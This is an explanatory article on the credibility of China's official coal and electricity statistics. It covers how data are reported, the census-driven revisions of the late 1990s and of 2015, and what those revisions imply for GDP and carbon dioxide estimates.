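# Credibility of China's official energy and electricity statistics

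## How China counts coal and electricity

China's official energy statistics are the figures that state bodies publish on how much coal, oil, gas and electricity the country produces, trades, stores and uses. The National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) compiles most of them. Electricity figures also come from the China Electricity Council (CEC), the power industry's association, and the National Energy Administration (NEA), the government body that announces national electricity consumption each month. Climate scientists use these statistics to estimate China's carbon dioxide emissions, the largest of any country, and economists use them to check its GDP. They may also help in detecting a concealed artificial intelligence (AI) programme. Data centres use a lot of power, so a government that wanted to hide a large AI programme would also have to omit its electricity use from the statistics or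 disguise it.

People have long argued about how far to trust China's energy figures. NBS has more than once raised its past coal figures by over a hundred million tonnes a year, the provinces' figures have added up to more than the national total, and local officials have at times had reasons to report too much or too little. In *China's Energy Statistics*, Sinton advised analysts in 2001 to treat the numbers as a starting point and to attach an explicit range of uncertainty to their conclusions. That is still sensible advice, but the range is probably much wider for coal than for electricity because of how each is counted.

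### Who reports to whom

Every industrial firm "above designated size" files its own monthly return on the fuels it bought, burned and held in stock, and coal producers file another on output, sales and stocks. Size is judged mainly by annual revenue. The threshold was 5 million yuan when Wang and Chandler (2011) described the system in *Understanding Energy Intensity Data in China*, but NBS changes the criteria from time to time. Wen (2016), then head of the NBS energy department, said in a talk titled *Energy End-Use and Energy Efficiency Statistics in China* that there were 380,000 such firms and that they accounted for 90% of industrial energy use.

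The remaining tenth is harder to measure. Statisticians mostly estimate smaller firms' energy use from samples, and they also survey a sample of households. Small producers of coal, gas and thermal power file a separate output return, which is due once a year, on 12 January, according to the Shanghai Bureau of Statistics' *能源统计报表制度* (2025), the city's edition of the national reporting forms. A small mine therefore reports once a year, if at all, while a big one reports almost every month. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories*, noted that most small enterprises had neither the records nor the qualified staff to report their energy use.

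Until about 2012, firms sent their returns to county offices, which passed them to the province and then to NBS, and people at each level could alter them. NBS then moved the larger firms to direct online reporting. Shine's *Power of Internet* (2011) reported that more than 600,000 enterprises, in industry and other sectors, would send raw data straight to national or state-approved provincial data centres by the end of February 2012. According to Wen, the system records each submission, change and review.

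Local officials are still involved in the process. Under the current survey rules, summarised in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *能源统计调查制度主要内容*, provincial bureaus organise the work. Each province also draws up its own energy accounts and sends them to NBS for review. In Shanghai, township and district offices still check and accept the returns in the days after firms file them. NBS itself copies in the previous year's figures, and neither the firm nor the local office may normally change them, which prevents them from inflating growth by lowering last year's base.

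Under the Statistics Law, which the Beijing Bureau of Statistics' *能源、水统计报表制度* (2026) reprints, an enterprise that files a false return can face a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, or up to 500,000 yuan in serious cases. These are small sums for a steelworks or a large mine.

For electricity, the provincial bureaus collect total use each month from power companies, grid companies and industry associations rather than from a survey of users. The CEC runs its own monthly survey, which draws on grid and generating companies and covers households and every sector. Its series does not exactly match that of NBS.

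### One year's coal figure, from February to the census

In late February 2015, before anyone had a full year of data, NBS announced in its annual statistical communiqué that coal consumption had fallen by 2.9% in 2014. People around the world quoted the figure within days. Korsbakken, Peters and Andrew explained in *Uncertainties around reductions in China's coal use and CO2 emissions* that the communiqué relies on reports from large businesses during the year and an estimate for December. Wang and Chandler added that NBS estimates December using the previous December's growth rate, which works badly in years when the trend changes direction.

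In the second quarter, NBS publishes the *China Statistical Abstract*, a short volume with revised totals. For 2014 it reported coal use in units of energy, and by that measure use rose by 0.06% rather than falling. NBS revises the totals again by about October, with more detail from the provinces, in the *China Statistical Yearbook*. The full accounts, fuel by fuel and sector by sector, appear in the *China Energy Statistical Yearbook*. Korsbakken and colleagues found that NBS usually does not revise the communiqué's growth rate for coal until that volume appears, about 18 months later.

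Even then the figure is provisional, because the National Bureau of Statistics (NBS) revises its data after each economic census. These censuses take place about every five years, and the first three gathered data for 2004, 2008 and 2013. Enumerators are supposed to visit every business, including those too small for the regular returns. NBS then corrects the figures for the census year and extrapolates backwards to revise earlier years, for which the census collected no data. After the third census, NBS revised figures as far back as 2000, according to an editorial note in its energy yearbook, *中国能源统计年鉴*. It raised its figure for coal-derived energy use in 2013 by almost 14%.

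The second census led to a similar but smaller revision, raising official coal consumption for 2007 by 5.5%, from 2,586 million to 2,727 million tonnes. A Chinese coal figure therefore needs two dates, the year it describes and the year of the statistical volume it comes from. Wang and Chandler complained that translators and journalists tend to repeat the number and leave out its qualifications.

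### The energy balance

The main table in the energy yearbook is the energy balance, which lists supply on one side and use on the other. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *主要统计指标解释*, a set of definitions, defines primary energy supply as production plus imports, minus exports, fuel for international ships and aircraft, and the change in stocks. The edition for the 2025 yearbook defines total consumption as the sum of final use, losses in converting energy from one form to another (such as coal into electricity), and losses in transport, distribution and storage.

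Apparent consumption, as derived from this table, is production plus net imports minus the net increase in stocks, so calculating it requires no data from coal users. The statistical difference is the part of recorded supply that is not assigned to any use in the table.

In a hypothetical country, mines produce 1,000 million tonnes of coal, of which 30 million go to village brickworks. These brickworks are too small to file returns, and the samples miss them too. In the first column, the mines report all their output. In the second, the small mines that supply the brickworks also leave those 30 million tonnes unreported.

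| Million tonnes | Mines report everything | Small mines hide 30 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Production | 1,000 | 970 |
| Net imports | 70 | 70 |
| Net increase in stocks | 20 | 20 |
| **Apparent consumption** | **1,050** | **1,020** |
| Power stations | 600 | 600 |
| Coke ovens and reporting factories | 370 | 370 |
| Households and others | 50 | 50 |
| **Reported use** | **1,020** | **1,020** |
| **Statistical difference** | **30** | **0** |

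The two sides of the second column agree perfectly because the same coal is missing from both, so the column is less accurate even though it looks better. A large statistical difference is good evidence of errors in the data, but a small one is only weak evidence that the data are accurate, especially where buyer and seller both have reasons to keep their trade off the books.

Korsbakken and colleagues calculated that China's apparent coal consumption in 2012 exceeded its reported consumption by 274 million tonnes, or 7.8%, based on figures published before the third census. Outside China, only the United States and India burned that much coal in total.

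Coal stocks are another weak point. The Shanghai rules require firms to count their coal at an exact moment and correct their records if they don't match the physical stock. But the rules bar a power station from counting coal that is still on its way, and a mine from counting coal it has already sold and sent off. When a power station buys directly from a mine, the coal in transit is therefore missing from both firms' stocks. This hardly matters in a steady year, but when prices swing and firms all build up or run down stocks at once, it can change apparent consumption even if the amount of coal burned stays the same.

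### Tonnes of coal and tonnes of coal equivalent

A tonne of coal is not a fixed amount of energy. Good anthracite gives more than twice the heat of lignite, the soft brown coal. To add fuels together, statisticians convert them into tonnes of coal equivalent (tce), a unit of about 29.3 gigajoules. The reference factors in the Shanghai Bureau of Statistics forms run as follows:

| One tonne of | tce |
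|---|---:|
| Anthracite | 0.9428 |
| Coking coal | 0.9 |
| Ordinary bituminous coal | 0.7143 |
| Lignite | 0.4286 |

Suppose a region burns 100 million tonnes of lignite and 100 million tonnes of ordinary bituminous coal, for a total of 200 million tonnes, or 114.3 million tonnes of coal equivalent (tce). The next year it burns 80 million tonnes of lignite and 116 million tonnes of bituminous coal. It would be correct to report either that its coal use fell by 2% in tonnes or that it rose by 2.5% in energy.

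For 2014, the communiqué reported that coal consumption fell 2.9% by weight, but later energy figures showed no change. The energy measure also includes trade and stock changes in coke and other coal products, so coal quality may not explain the whole difference. The International Energy Agency used the weight figure and estimated that China's emissions from fossil fuels had fallen by about 1.5%. BP, the oil company, used other Chinese data for its annual statistical review and estimated a rise of 0.9%. Korsbakken and colleagues used the energy figures, because the carbon in coal follows its heat content more closely than its weight, and estimated a rise of 0.8%. The error came from treating a change in weight as a change in energy, not from falsified data.

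Converting physical quantities of coal to tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) also introduces errors. Firms that used more than 10,000 tce in the previous year must measure the heat value of the raw coal they burn. Other firms use a reference factor. The single factor for ordinary bituminous coal covers everything from about 4,500 to 5,500 kilocalories per kilogram, so it overstates the energy by 11% at the bottom of that range and understates it by 9% at the top. Provinces fill in their balances in both physical units and tce, according to the form list in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *能源统计报表制度* (2024), so the two versions can be compared.

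### Why electricity is easier to count

In the electricity balance, generation plus net imports equals use plus line losses, the power lost as heat in wires and transformers. The balance needs almost no term for stocks, because grids store so little electricity. Even pumped-storage plants, which use electricity to pump water uphill and recover most of that electricity later, report only the electricity they lose in the process as consumption.

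Meters record the electricity that leaves a power station and the electricity that reaches a customer. Payments depend on both readings, so the seller loses money if a reading is too low and the buyer loses money if it is too high. If generators send out 1,000 terawatt-hours in a year, imports add 5 and customers' meters record 955, the remaining 50 are losses. If someone taps the wires and takes 10 terawatt-hours unmetered, the customers' total drops to 945 and the apparent losses rise to 60. Engineers know roughly how much their lines should lose, so they would have reason to question a jump of that size. Shanghai's grid company must report its line-loss rate and peak load to the statistical bureau every year.

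Coal is harder to count than electricity, partly because it is stored in heaps and traders blend different grades. Washing plants also remove rock, turning a tonne of raw coal into less than a tonne of clean coal plus some low-grade remainder, and a clerk can mistakenly count the same fuel both before and after washing. According to Wang and Chandler, more than 1,100 counties had operating coal mines, and Guan and colleagues estimate that small firms produced 31% of coal output in 2009.

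Figures for Shaanxi province in 2008, which Wang and Chandler took from the coal industry's yearbook, show how much the quality of the data varies. Six mines of the state company Shenhua had a capacity of 65 million tonnes and produced 65 million. The 362 mines owned by towns and villages were listed with a capacity of 26.6 million tonnes and an output of 83.1 million, about three times as much. One of those last two figures must be badly wrong, but it isn't clear which.

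These are reasons to expect better data for electricity, and the census revisions are consistent with that. When NBS raised its figure for 2007 coal consumption by 5.5%, it left hydropower unchanged at 485 billion kilowatt-hours and nuclear power at 62 billion. Wang and Chandler took such stability as grounds for high confidence, but these figures may have stayed the same because nobody checked them. A census of businesses finds firms that the regular survey missed, and it is not clear that anybody remeasured a dam's output. Even a good meter doesn't stop someone from changing the figure after the reading, or record electricity that bypasses it.

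The Shanghai rules exempt the armed forces from reporting, yet the electricity form defines its scope as all consuming units and households in the area. It is unclear from the text whether the total includes power that military sites buy from the grid.

A gigawatt (GW) measures power, the rate at which a machine or a city draws electricity. A terawatt-hour (TWh), which is a billion kilowatt-hours, measures energy, the amount of electricity that flows over a period. A year has 8,760 hours, so a steady draw of 1 GW adds up to 8.76 TWh a year, and dividing annual terawatt-hours by 8.76 gives average gigawatts. The 485 TWh of hydropower in 2007 therefore averaged about 55 GW. The dams' combined capacity was higher because rivers do not run full all year.

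## The reported fall in coal use in the late 1990s

According to the official figures of the time, China's energy use peaked in 1996, fell for three years and barely changed in the fourth. Official GDP still grew by at least 7% a year. Lewis, Fridley and colleagues (2003) traced the whole decline to coal burned by final users, mainly in industry. Use of oil and electricity kept growing.

The size of the reported fall varies between yearbooks. The table below compares the first published figure for each year, collected by Sinton, an energy analyst at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, with the figure from the 2004 yearbook of the National Bureau of Statistics of China. That yearbook gives coal only as a share of the total, so the figures in the last column were calculated by multiplying the total by coal's share.

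| Million tce | All energy, first figure | All energy, 2004 yearbook | Coal, first figure | Coal, 2004 yearbook |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1996 | 1,388 | 1,389 | 1,041 | 1,038 |
| 1997 | 1,420 | 1,378 | 1,044 | 988 |
| 1998 | 1,360 | 1,322 | 974 | 920 |
| 1999 | 1,220 | 1,301 | 819 | 885 |
| 2000 | 1,280 | 1,303 | 858 | 861 |

In NBS's initial figures, coal use held steady in 1997 and then fell sharply, to 21% below its 1996 level by 1999. In its revised figures, the decline began a year earlier and reached 15% by 1999. Sinton noticed that the revisions had grown. In the early and middle 1990s, NBS had revised each year's coal figure by less than 2%, except for 1993, when several provinces reportedly submitted no energy balance. It revised the figures for 1997 to 1999 by 5 to 8%, two of them downwards and one upwards. He took this to mean that NBS had come to trust its incoming returns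 less. NBS had fewer than half a dozen people compiling national energy statistics.

### Could industry have saved that much coal?

NBS spokesmen defended the numbers by pointing to greater efficiency, a shift towards lighter industries and a switch to other fuels, according to the 2006 China Brief article *China's Botched Coal Statistics*. Some of these changes certainly happened. The government shut 12.3 GW of small, wasteful generating units by 2001, and city families who moved into new flats gave up coal stoves for gas and central heating.

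Sinton doubted that such changes were big enough to explain the reported fall. Eight industries, including steel, chemicals and building materials, accounted for 44% of final energy use in 1998. Output of most of their energy-intensive products kept rising, while the fuel needed per tonne fell only gradually. The household figures also looked odd, because reported rural coal use dropped suddenly after 1996 even though rural homes were getting bigger and hardly any had gas for cooking. Greater efficiency might explain why coal use stopped growing, but a 15% fall in three years is much harder to explain this way.

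### Mines that closed on paper

In 1995, mines owned by townships and villages produced 49% of China's coal, up from 18% in 1980. Many were dangerous and polluting, and in the late 1990s the central government ordered tens of thousands of small mines to shut. By the end of 2000 it reported that 46,000 of the 74,000 coal mines operating in 1997 had closed.

Many of the officially closed mines reopened or never stopped operating. Local governments wanted the tax revenue, and China Brief says they evaded the national cap on production by under-reporting how much coal their areas mined and burned. NBS would also have found it awkward to publish output from mines that officially no longer existed.

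The energy balance revealed unreported coal production. China's reported coal use exceeded its reported output by 195 million tonnes in 1999 and 175 million in 2000, and net exports over the two years added 99 million to the gap. Sinton estimated that running down stockpiles could cover roughly the exports, which left about 370 million tonnes, or 15% of coal use over the two years, with no recorded origin. Statistical offices usually count producers better than consumers because there are fewer producers, but in this case consumers had reported coal that the mines had not.

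Sinton roughly calculated that if half the closed mines had reopened, and each dug the 8,000 tonnes a year typical of a small mine, they would have produced about 183 million tonnes a year, close to the annual gap. He called this merely hypothetical, but Chinese specialists arrived at similar amounts. China Brief reports that Liu Xueyi and Liu Anhua of the China Energy Research Association put unreported output at 52 million tonnes in 1998, 225 million in 1999, 260 million in 2000 and about 175 million in each of the next two years. Pan Weier, who wrote an annual review of the coal industry, estimated 209 million tonnes for 2001.

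Sinton concluded that the production figures from 1998 onwards were too low but that the consumption figures might be close to accurate, since NBS seemed to have counted the missing coal where it was used. However, researchers at China's Energy Research Institute rebuilt the 1998 accounts from engineering data and found that the consumption figure was also too low, by about 155 million tonnes.

### Rawski's argument from energy to GDP

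Thomas Rawski, an economist at the University of Pittsburgh, concluded instead from the same numbers that China's GDP figures were badly inflated (*What is happening to China's GDP statistics?*, 2001). According to official statistics, real GDP grew by 24.7% from 1997 to 2000 while energy consumption fell by 12.8%. If both figures were right, energy use per unit of GDP had fallen by 30% in three years (0.872 divided by 1.247 is 0.70). Rawski thought this implausible because energy use, employment and prices had all risen along with output during comparable spurts of growth in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, and in China itself ten years earlier.

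Rawski also noted that official industrial output rose by 10.75% in 1998, while physical output fell for 53 of 94 major products. Airlines cut fares by 30 to 40% that year, yet domestic passenger miles rose by only 2.2%. Since flyers were richer than most people and their incomes were probably rising faster, Rawski took 2.2% as a generous upper bound for growth in the whole economy, against an official 7.8%. His alternative growth estimates, which he described as "little more than guesses", were −2% to +2% for 1998, −2.5% to +2% for 1999 and 2 to 3% for 2000.

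Rawski's energy argument works only if the energy figures are right. An implausible ratio of energy use to GDP shows that at least one of the two figures is wrong, but not which. Rawski documented falsification of economic data at every level of government but took the energy series as given, although it passed through many of the same local offices. Officials there had reason to overstate GDP, which helped their careers, and to understate coal output, which hid the mines they had failed to close. Both kinds of misreporting would make energy use per unit of GDP appear to fall.

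Rawski's figure of a 12.8% fall was doubtful even on the official data. The 2001 yearbook of the National Bureau of Statistics of China gave 1,378 million tce for 1997 and a provisional 1,280 million for 2000, a fall of 7.1%. A year later the bureau raised the 2000 figure to 1,303 million, which cut the fall to 5.4%. Rawski's own table gives a cumulative decline of 5.5% up to 2001, although the yearly changes printed beside it compound to about 12%.

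Correcting the energy data removes only some of the doubt about the official GDP figures. Even if energy use had stayed flat after 1997, with GDP up by 24.7%, energy use per unit of GDP would have fallen by 20% in three years, which is fast. The airline argument doesn't depend on coal. So a reader in 2001 had grounds to suspect that growth was overstated, but much weaker grounds for thinking it had nearly stopped. Rawski seems to have changed his view later. *China's GDP Growth May be Understated* (Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin, 2017) lists a 2008 work by Perkins and Rawski among those defending the data as generally accurate, and adds in a footnote that this is the same Rawski.

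### A check from orbit

Burning fuel at high temperatures produces nitrogen oxides, and a satellite can measure one of them, nitrogen dioxide, from the sunlight it absorbs. These measurements offered a check on the coal figures that did not rely on Chinese reporting. *Verification of energy consumption in China* (Akimoto, Ohara and colleagues, 2006) compared three official versions of China's energy use: the national table in the energy yearbook, the sum of the yearbook's provincial tables, and the balances of the International Energy Agency. The three versions disagreed about coal. *NOx emission trends for China, 1995–2004* (Zhang, Streets and colleagues, 2007) found that coal burned as fuel fell by 13% between 1996 and 2000 in the national table but by only 2% in the provincial ones.

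Akimoto and colleagues compared the growth in nitrogen oxide emissions that each version implied for 1996 to 2002 with the growth in nitrogen dioxide over the North China Plain. The nitrogen dioxide figure was the average of two published analyses of measurements by GOME, a European satellite instrument.

| 1996 to 2002 | Growth |
|---|---:|
| Nitrogen dioxide measured by satellite | about 50% |
| Emissions implied by provincial tables | 25% |
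| Emissions implied by International Energy Agency balances | 15% |
| Emissions implied by national table | below 15% |

They judged that the provincial figures could barely fit within the uncertainty, though these might also be low after 1999. They advised scientists not to use the other two, which fell outside it, for estimating emissions in this period.

The satellite result is good evidence against a large fall in fuel use but a poor guide to how many tonnes were missing. Even the best of the three versions explained only half the measured growth. Diesel engines also emit nitrogen oxides, and emissions from cement kilns could rise without any extra coal. Zhang and colleagues reported that the new type of kiln spreading through China released about nine times as much nitrogen oxide per kilogram of coal as the old shaft kilns.

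Zhang and colleagues ran a similar comparison up to 2004, using the provincial coal figures. Their estimate of emissions grew by 61%, while the satellite readings grew by 95%. The two matched well in summer but diverged in winter, and the researchers argued that a systematic error in the fuel data would not appear only in winter. So at least part of the mismatch was probably due to atmospheric conditions or assumptions about winter emissions.

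### What the 2004 census changed

The 2004 economic census led NBS to raise its energy figures. In February 2006 it published new totals that China Brief compared with the old ones:

| Million tce | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2001 | 1,349 | 1,432 | +6.2% |
| 2002 | 1,482 | 1,518 | +2.4% |
| 2003 | 1,709 | 1,750 | +2.4% |
| 2004 | 1,970 | 2,032 | +3.1% |

The revision raised reported energy use in 2001 from below the 1996 peak of 1,389 million tce to above it. NBS gave the revision little publicity and at first published no breakdown by fuel. If the whole increase for 2001 was coal, it came to 116 million tonnes, well short of the 175 to 209 million that Chinese specialists had estimated.

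The first revision was also incomplete. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2017) explain in *Variations of China's emission estimates* that the revised national energy balances covered only 1999 to 2003. Until NBS revised the figures for 1996 to 1998, after the 2008 census, any data series for the late 1990s had to join an unrevised figure for 1998 to a revised one for 1999. Both revisions raised reported national energy use towards the provincial totals, mainly by changing the coal data.

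NBS revised its figures for coal output the most. Tu (2013), in *China's Coal Plan Needs Political Accountability and Accurate Statistical Reporting*, notes that NBS first reported 998 million tonnes for 2000, and that its figure was 39% higher after the revisions of 2006 and 2010. The increase of about 390 million tonnes was larger than any estimate made at the time. Sinton had been right about production but too optimistic about consumption, which NBS also had to raise.

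The censuses therefore made unreported mines a more likely explanation than the others, although they did not rule those out. China mined about 1,390 million tonnes of coal in 2000, according to the revised figure, against 1,361 million in 1995, which NBS has not revised. Under-reporting had made roughly flat output look like a slump. Because the economy grew over those five years, some of the saving and fuel-switching was probably real.

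### Electricity in the same years

Between 1997 and 2000, China's electricity use rose by 19% while its reported coal use fell by 11%. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *7-7 Consumption of Total Energy and Its Main Varieties by Sector (1997)* gives electricity use of 1,128 TWh and coal use of 1,392 million tonnes. Its *7-9 Consumption of Total Energy and Its Main Varieties by Sector (2000)* gives 1,347 TWh and 1,245 million tonnes.

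The electricity figures are hard to reconcile with Rawski's low growth rates. Electricity use per unit of output fell by an unremarkable 4% or so in those three years if official GDP is right, but rose by between 11 and 22% if GDP grew within his range of guesses. Such a rise might conceivably occur in an economy that is replacing coal stoves and adding appliances, but the official growth rate fits the electricity figures more easily. This doesn't prove that either the GDP or the electricity figures are right, since officials could have inflated both.

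Better evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' sector-by-sector comparison of the provincial and national coal tables. The two differed by at most 4% for coal burned in power stations between 1995 and 2004, but in 2002 the provinces' total was 44% higher than the national figure for industrial coal and 35% higher for households and other small users. The coal missing from the national figures seems to have gone mostly to small local buyers such as village factories, while large power stations bought from large mines that kept proper accounts.

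Even so, official figures implied that power stations produced 14% more electricity per unit of fuel in 2000 than in 1996. Zhang and colleagues knew of no technical advance that could explain so quick a change, and suggested the closure of small generating units as one possible cause. Rawski had noticed that the official efficiency of thermal generation fell in 1998. The improvement may have been real and come in the other years, or power stations may have burned more coal than they reported. If they did, the coal accounts would be wrong even where the electricity meters were right.

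## The 2015 upward revision of coal consumption

After the third economic census, NBS raised its coal consumption figures, with the largest increase, about 600 million tonnes, for 2012. The unrevised figures had mostly missed consumption, rather than mine output as in the late 1990s, and the resulting gap between supply and recorded use had been growing in NBS's own tables for several years.

### From a footnote to the front page

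The first signs of the revision appeared in February 2015, in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China on the 2014 National Economic and Social Development*. The communiqué drew attention for the 2.9% fall in coal use it reported, but in an endnote the bureau also raised its figure for 2013 coal output from 3.68 billion to 3.97 billion tonnes, citing the census.

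The change to consumption had no endnote, but a reader could infer it from published figures. The National Bureau of Statistics of China (NBS) put total energy use in 2014 at 4.26 billion tce, 2.2% more than in 2013, which implies about 4.17 billion for 2013. A year earlier, its *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China on the 2013 National Economic and Social Development* had put 2013 energy use at 3.75 billion. Coal made up 66.0% of the 2014 total, or 2.81 billion tce. The old coal figure for 2013 was 2.475 billion, according to a table from the 2014 abstract that appears in China Energy Portal's *2013 detailed electricity statistics*. NBS also reported that coal use fell in 2014, so nearly all of the 14% difference between the two coal figures must have come from the revision.

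In May 2015, NBS published new energy totals and coal shares for every year since 2000 in the *China Statistical Abstract*. It did not explain the changes or give tonnages. The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Recent statistical revisions suggest higher historical coal consumption in China* (2015), published on 16 September, compared the new figures with the old ones. Measured by energy content, the new figures were up to 14% higher for coal consumption and up to 7% higher for coal production. The agency also estimated the missing tonnages, using industry reports, surveys and interviews to judge the average heat content of a tonne of Chinese coal. It concluded that tonnage had fallen by about 2% in 2014.

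The official tonnages appeared in the energy yearbook, whose publication Dialogue Earth's *China's coal conundrum* dates to 1 August and the International Energy Agency's *Special data release with revisions for People's Republic of China* (2015) dates to September. Reuters covered the new data in September, according to Carbon Pulse's *China's coal use up to 17% higher than reported* (2015), but the coverage drew little notice. The revision became widely noticed on 3 November, when the New York Times ran Buckley's *China Burns Much More Coal Than Reported, Complicating Climate Talks* (2015) on its front page, more than eight months after the communiqué and a few weeks before the Paris climate conference. NBS did not immediately confirm the revision to reporters, and the yearbook figures were not on its website, according to AFP's *China raises coal use figures by billions of tonnes* (2015).

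### Why the percentages differ

Press reports and research papers put the revision at 17%, 14% or 13.6%. All three are right, but they measure different things. In the table below, the old energy figure for 2012 and the new figure for total energy in 2013 are calculated from the next year's figure and its published growth rate.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coal consumption, 2012 (million tonnes) | about 3,500 | about 4,100 | +17% |
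| Energy from coal, 2012 (million tce) | 2,410 | 2,755 | +14% |
| Energy from coal, 2013 (million tce) | 2,475 | about 2,810 | +13.6% |
| All energy, 2013 (million tce) | 3,750 | about 4,170 | +11% |
| Coal output, 2013 (million tonnes) | 3,680 | 3,970 | +8% |

The newspaper's 17% is the upward revision to the tonnes of coal burned in 2012. The American agency's 14% is the largest upward revision for any year, measured by the coal's energy content. Korsbakken and colleagues calculated the 13.6% for 2013, the last year with both an old and a new figure. They found that NBS had raised the energy figure by 12 to 14% for every year since 2005, and by less for earlier years.

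The newly counted coal may have been of poor quality, since the revision raised tonnage by 17% but energy content by only 14%. If the extra 600 million tonnes contained 345 million tce, each tonne held about 0.58 tce, compared with 0.69 for the coal already counted. This would be consistent with small factories burning low-grade coal.

The research firm Bloomberg New Energy Finance found that the revisions raised total coal consumption for 2000 to 2012 by 7% in tonnes but 11% in energy, according to a summary on the blog of NRDC, a US environmental group. The revisions therefore raised the estimated heat content of an average tonne over the whole period, but lowered it for 2012. NBS seems to have changed its estimates of heat content as well as tonnage, so the quality of the added coal cannot be worked out from the totals alone.

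### Coal with no recorded user

NBS revised coal consumption upward by about twice the percentage it applied to output. It could do this because the old accounts showed more coal supplied than reported as used. David Fridley, an analyst at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, told NRDC that this gap, called the statistical difference, had grown from 55 million tonnes in 2009 to 274 million in 2012. In the revised accounts for 2013, it was 6 million.

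These numbers fit the timing of the censuses. The second census covered 2008, and the difference was small in 2009, then widened each year as the list of known businesses aged. The samples that NBS uses for small firms can't easily represent workshops that opened after the list was made. This explanation is an inference from the dates, but people close to the data said similar things. According to Fridley, NBS had only estimated energy use below the county level before 2009, and the growing difference was one reason it sent enumerators to the lowest local levels in the 2013 census. Song Guojun, an environmental economist at Renmin University, told AFP that the official system had never counted many uses of coal in counties, and even in cities.

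The International Energy Agency published its own coal balance for 2012 before and after the revision. Its tonnages are somewhat lower than those of NBS, so recorded use rises by 436 million tonnes rather than 600 million, but the balance shows where the coal came from and where it went.

| Million tonnes, 2012 | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Production | 3,401 | 3,506 | +105 |
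| **Apparent consumption** | **3,686** | **3,917** | **+231** |
| Power stations, coke ovens and other conversion | 2,554 | 2,680 | +126 |
| The energy industry's own use | 112 | 139 | +27 |
| Industry | 548 | 757 | +209 |
| Other final users | 200 | 274 | +74 |
| **Statistical difference** | **272** | **68** | **−204** |

Nearly half of the added consumption, 204 million tonnes, was coal already counted in the supply figures before the revision. Higher production figures account for another 105 million tonnes, and changes to the trade and stock figures account for the rest.

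Unrecorded mining could account for only about half of the coal that NBS added to consumption, even on NBS's figures, which show a much larger correction to output. NBS raised output by 290 million tonnes for 2013 and consumption by 600 million tonnes for the neighbouring year. Mines or ports had properly reported the remaining coal, but its users had not. Small illegal mines certainly existed, and the government had tried and often failed to shut them, but these figures make it difficult to accept Bloomberg New Energy Finance's explanation at the time that such mines produced the vast majority of the missing coal.

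Most of those users were not power stations. Coal use in industry rose by 38% in the agency's balance, against 5% for conversion, a category that includes coke ovens as well as power stations. Ayaka Jones, who had written the American agency's note in September, told Buckley that much of the change came from heavy industry, including cement and coal-chemical plants, and that the correction for power generation was far smaller. Bloomberg New Energy Finance found that NBS had lowered its figures for coal burned in power stations by 6.3% over 2000 to 2012. Bloomberg also traced 80% of the extra industrial coal to sectors such as petrochemicals and textiles, which doesn't match Jones's account well.

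In the late 1990s, too, the provincial and national tables had matched for power stations but differed for other users. Still, a downward correction of 6.3% is large enough to suggest that even the best-documented users' coal accounts had been wrong. NBS did not explain the error, but it may have counted other users' coal under power generation.

The near-perfect balance for 2013 should be read with caution. The gap of six million tonnes is about 0.14% of the coal China consumed that year, and raw returns from hundreds of thousands of firms are unlikely to agree so closely. In reply to a question from the public, the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2023) explained that it calculates national energy use mainly from supply and uses consumption data as a supplement. It said that provinces start from consumption, which is one reason their figures do not add up to the national total. If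 NBS used the same method in 2015, it probably adjusted consumption to match supply, which would partly explain the small gap.

### Concealment or undercounting

Headlines in November 2015 suggested that China had been hiding some of its coal consumption. Dialogue Earth thought poor data collection was a likelier explanation, partly because NBS had also raised its figures for non-fossil energy, by a larger percentage than coal. A government trying to make its energy use look cleaner would have had little reason to understate non-fossil energy.

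There are better reasons to doubt that the central government deliberately deceived anyone. NBS had published both sides of the coal balance every year, so anyone who bought the yearbook could see a gap of 274 million tonnes. It then commissioned the count that closed the gap and published the results at an awkward time. The government also had little to gain abroad from a low figure, because its main climate promise was that emissions would stop rising by about 2030, at a level it had not specified. The old figures also did little to make its efficiency record look better. If reported coal use was between 12 and 14% too low in every year from 2005 on, the reported change in coal use per unit of GDP since 2005 was off by 2% at most.

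The old figures were more convenient for domestic policy. The government had set a ceiling of 4.2 billion tonnes on coal use in 2020. The old accounts showed consumption of 3.5 billion tonnes in 2012, which left plenty of room for growth, but Buckley reported that on the new figures China had already burned 4.2 billion tonnes in 2013. Lin Boqiang, an energy economist at Xiamen University, told him that officials accepted the need for a correction but had kept quiet about it, partly because it made clean-energy goals harder to set and assess. Neither NBS nor the energy authorities answered the newspaper's questions. It is fair to criticise NBS for handling the correction so quietly, but its silence is weak evidence that it had falsified the earlier data.

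Some concealment probably happened at the local level. Dialogue Earth pointed to the many small steel mills and coal mines built without official approval, whose owners had strong reason not to file accurate energy returns. Such concealment would have misled NBS along with the rest of the state. The published totals do not separate these firms from those that never received a form, so how much of the 600 million tonnes each group burned cannot be determined from them. The evidence fits undercounting, with an unknown amount of local evasion, better than a central government plan to hide coal use.

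Elizabeth Economy, in *China Recalculates Its Coal Consumption*, saw the publication itself as good news because it came from a government that "thrives on opacity". But NBS did not explain how it derived the new numbers. This matters most for the years before 2013, for which it had to extrapolate.

### Carbon dioxide

To convert the revision into emissions, Korsbakken and colleagues multiplied the added energy by the carbon in each unit of energy and by the share of that carbon that burns. The calculation for coal in 2013 is roughly as follows. The extra 335 million tce equal 9.8 million terajoules. At 26.32 tonnes of carbon per terajoule, they contain 258 million tonnes of carbon, of which 92%, or 238 million tonnes, burns. Each tonne of carbon burned produces 44/12 tonnes of carbon dioxide, for a total of about 870 million tonnes.

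They estimated that the revisions, including the smaller ones to oil and gas, added 925 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to China's emissions for 2013. This was an increase of 11.2% and more than Germany's annual emissions. For 2000 to 2013 together, they estimated an addition of 7.6 billion tonnes, or 9.2%, with coal responsible for 98% of it.

The International Energy Agency told Buckley that its estimates for 2011 and 2012 would rise by only 4 to 6%. The likely reason is that the agency had already counted some of the coal that had no recorded user. Its figure for apparent consumption in 2012 rose by 6%, much less than recorded use. How much any estimate of China's emissions had to change therefore depended on whether its compilers had started from apparent consumption or recorded use. Korsbakken and colleagues warned that some estimates might need to rise only slightly, or even fall.

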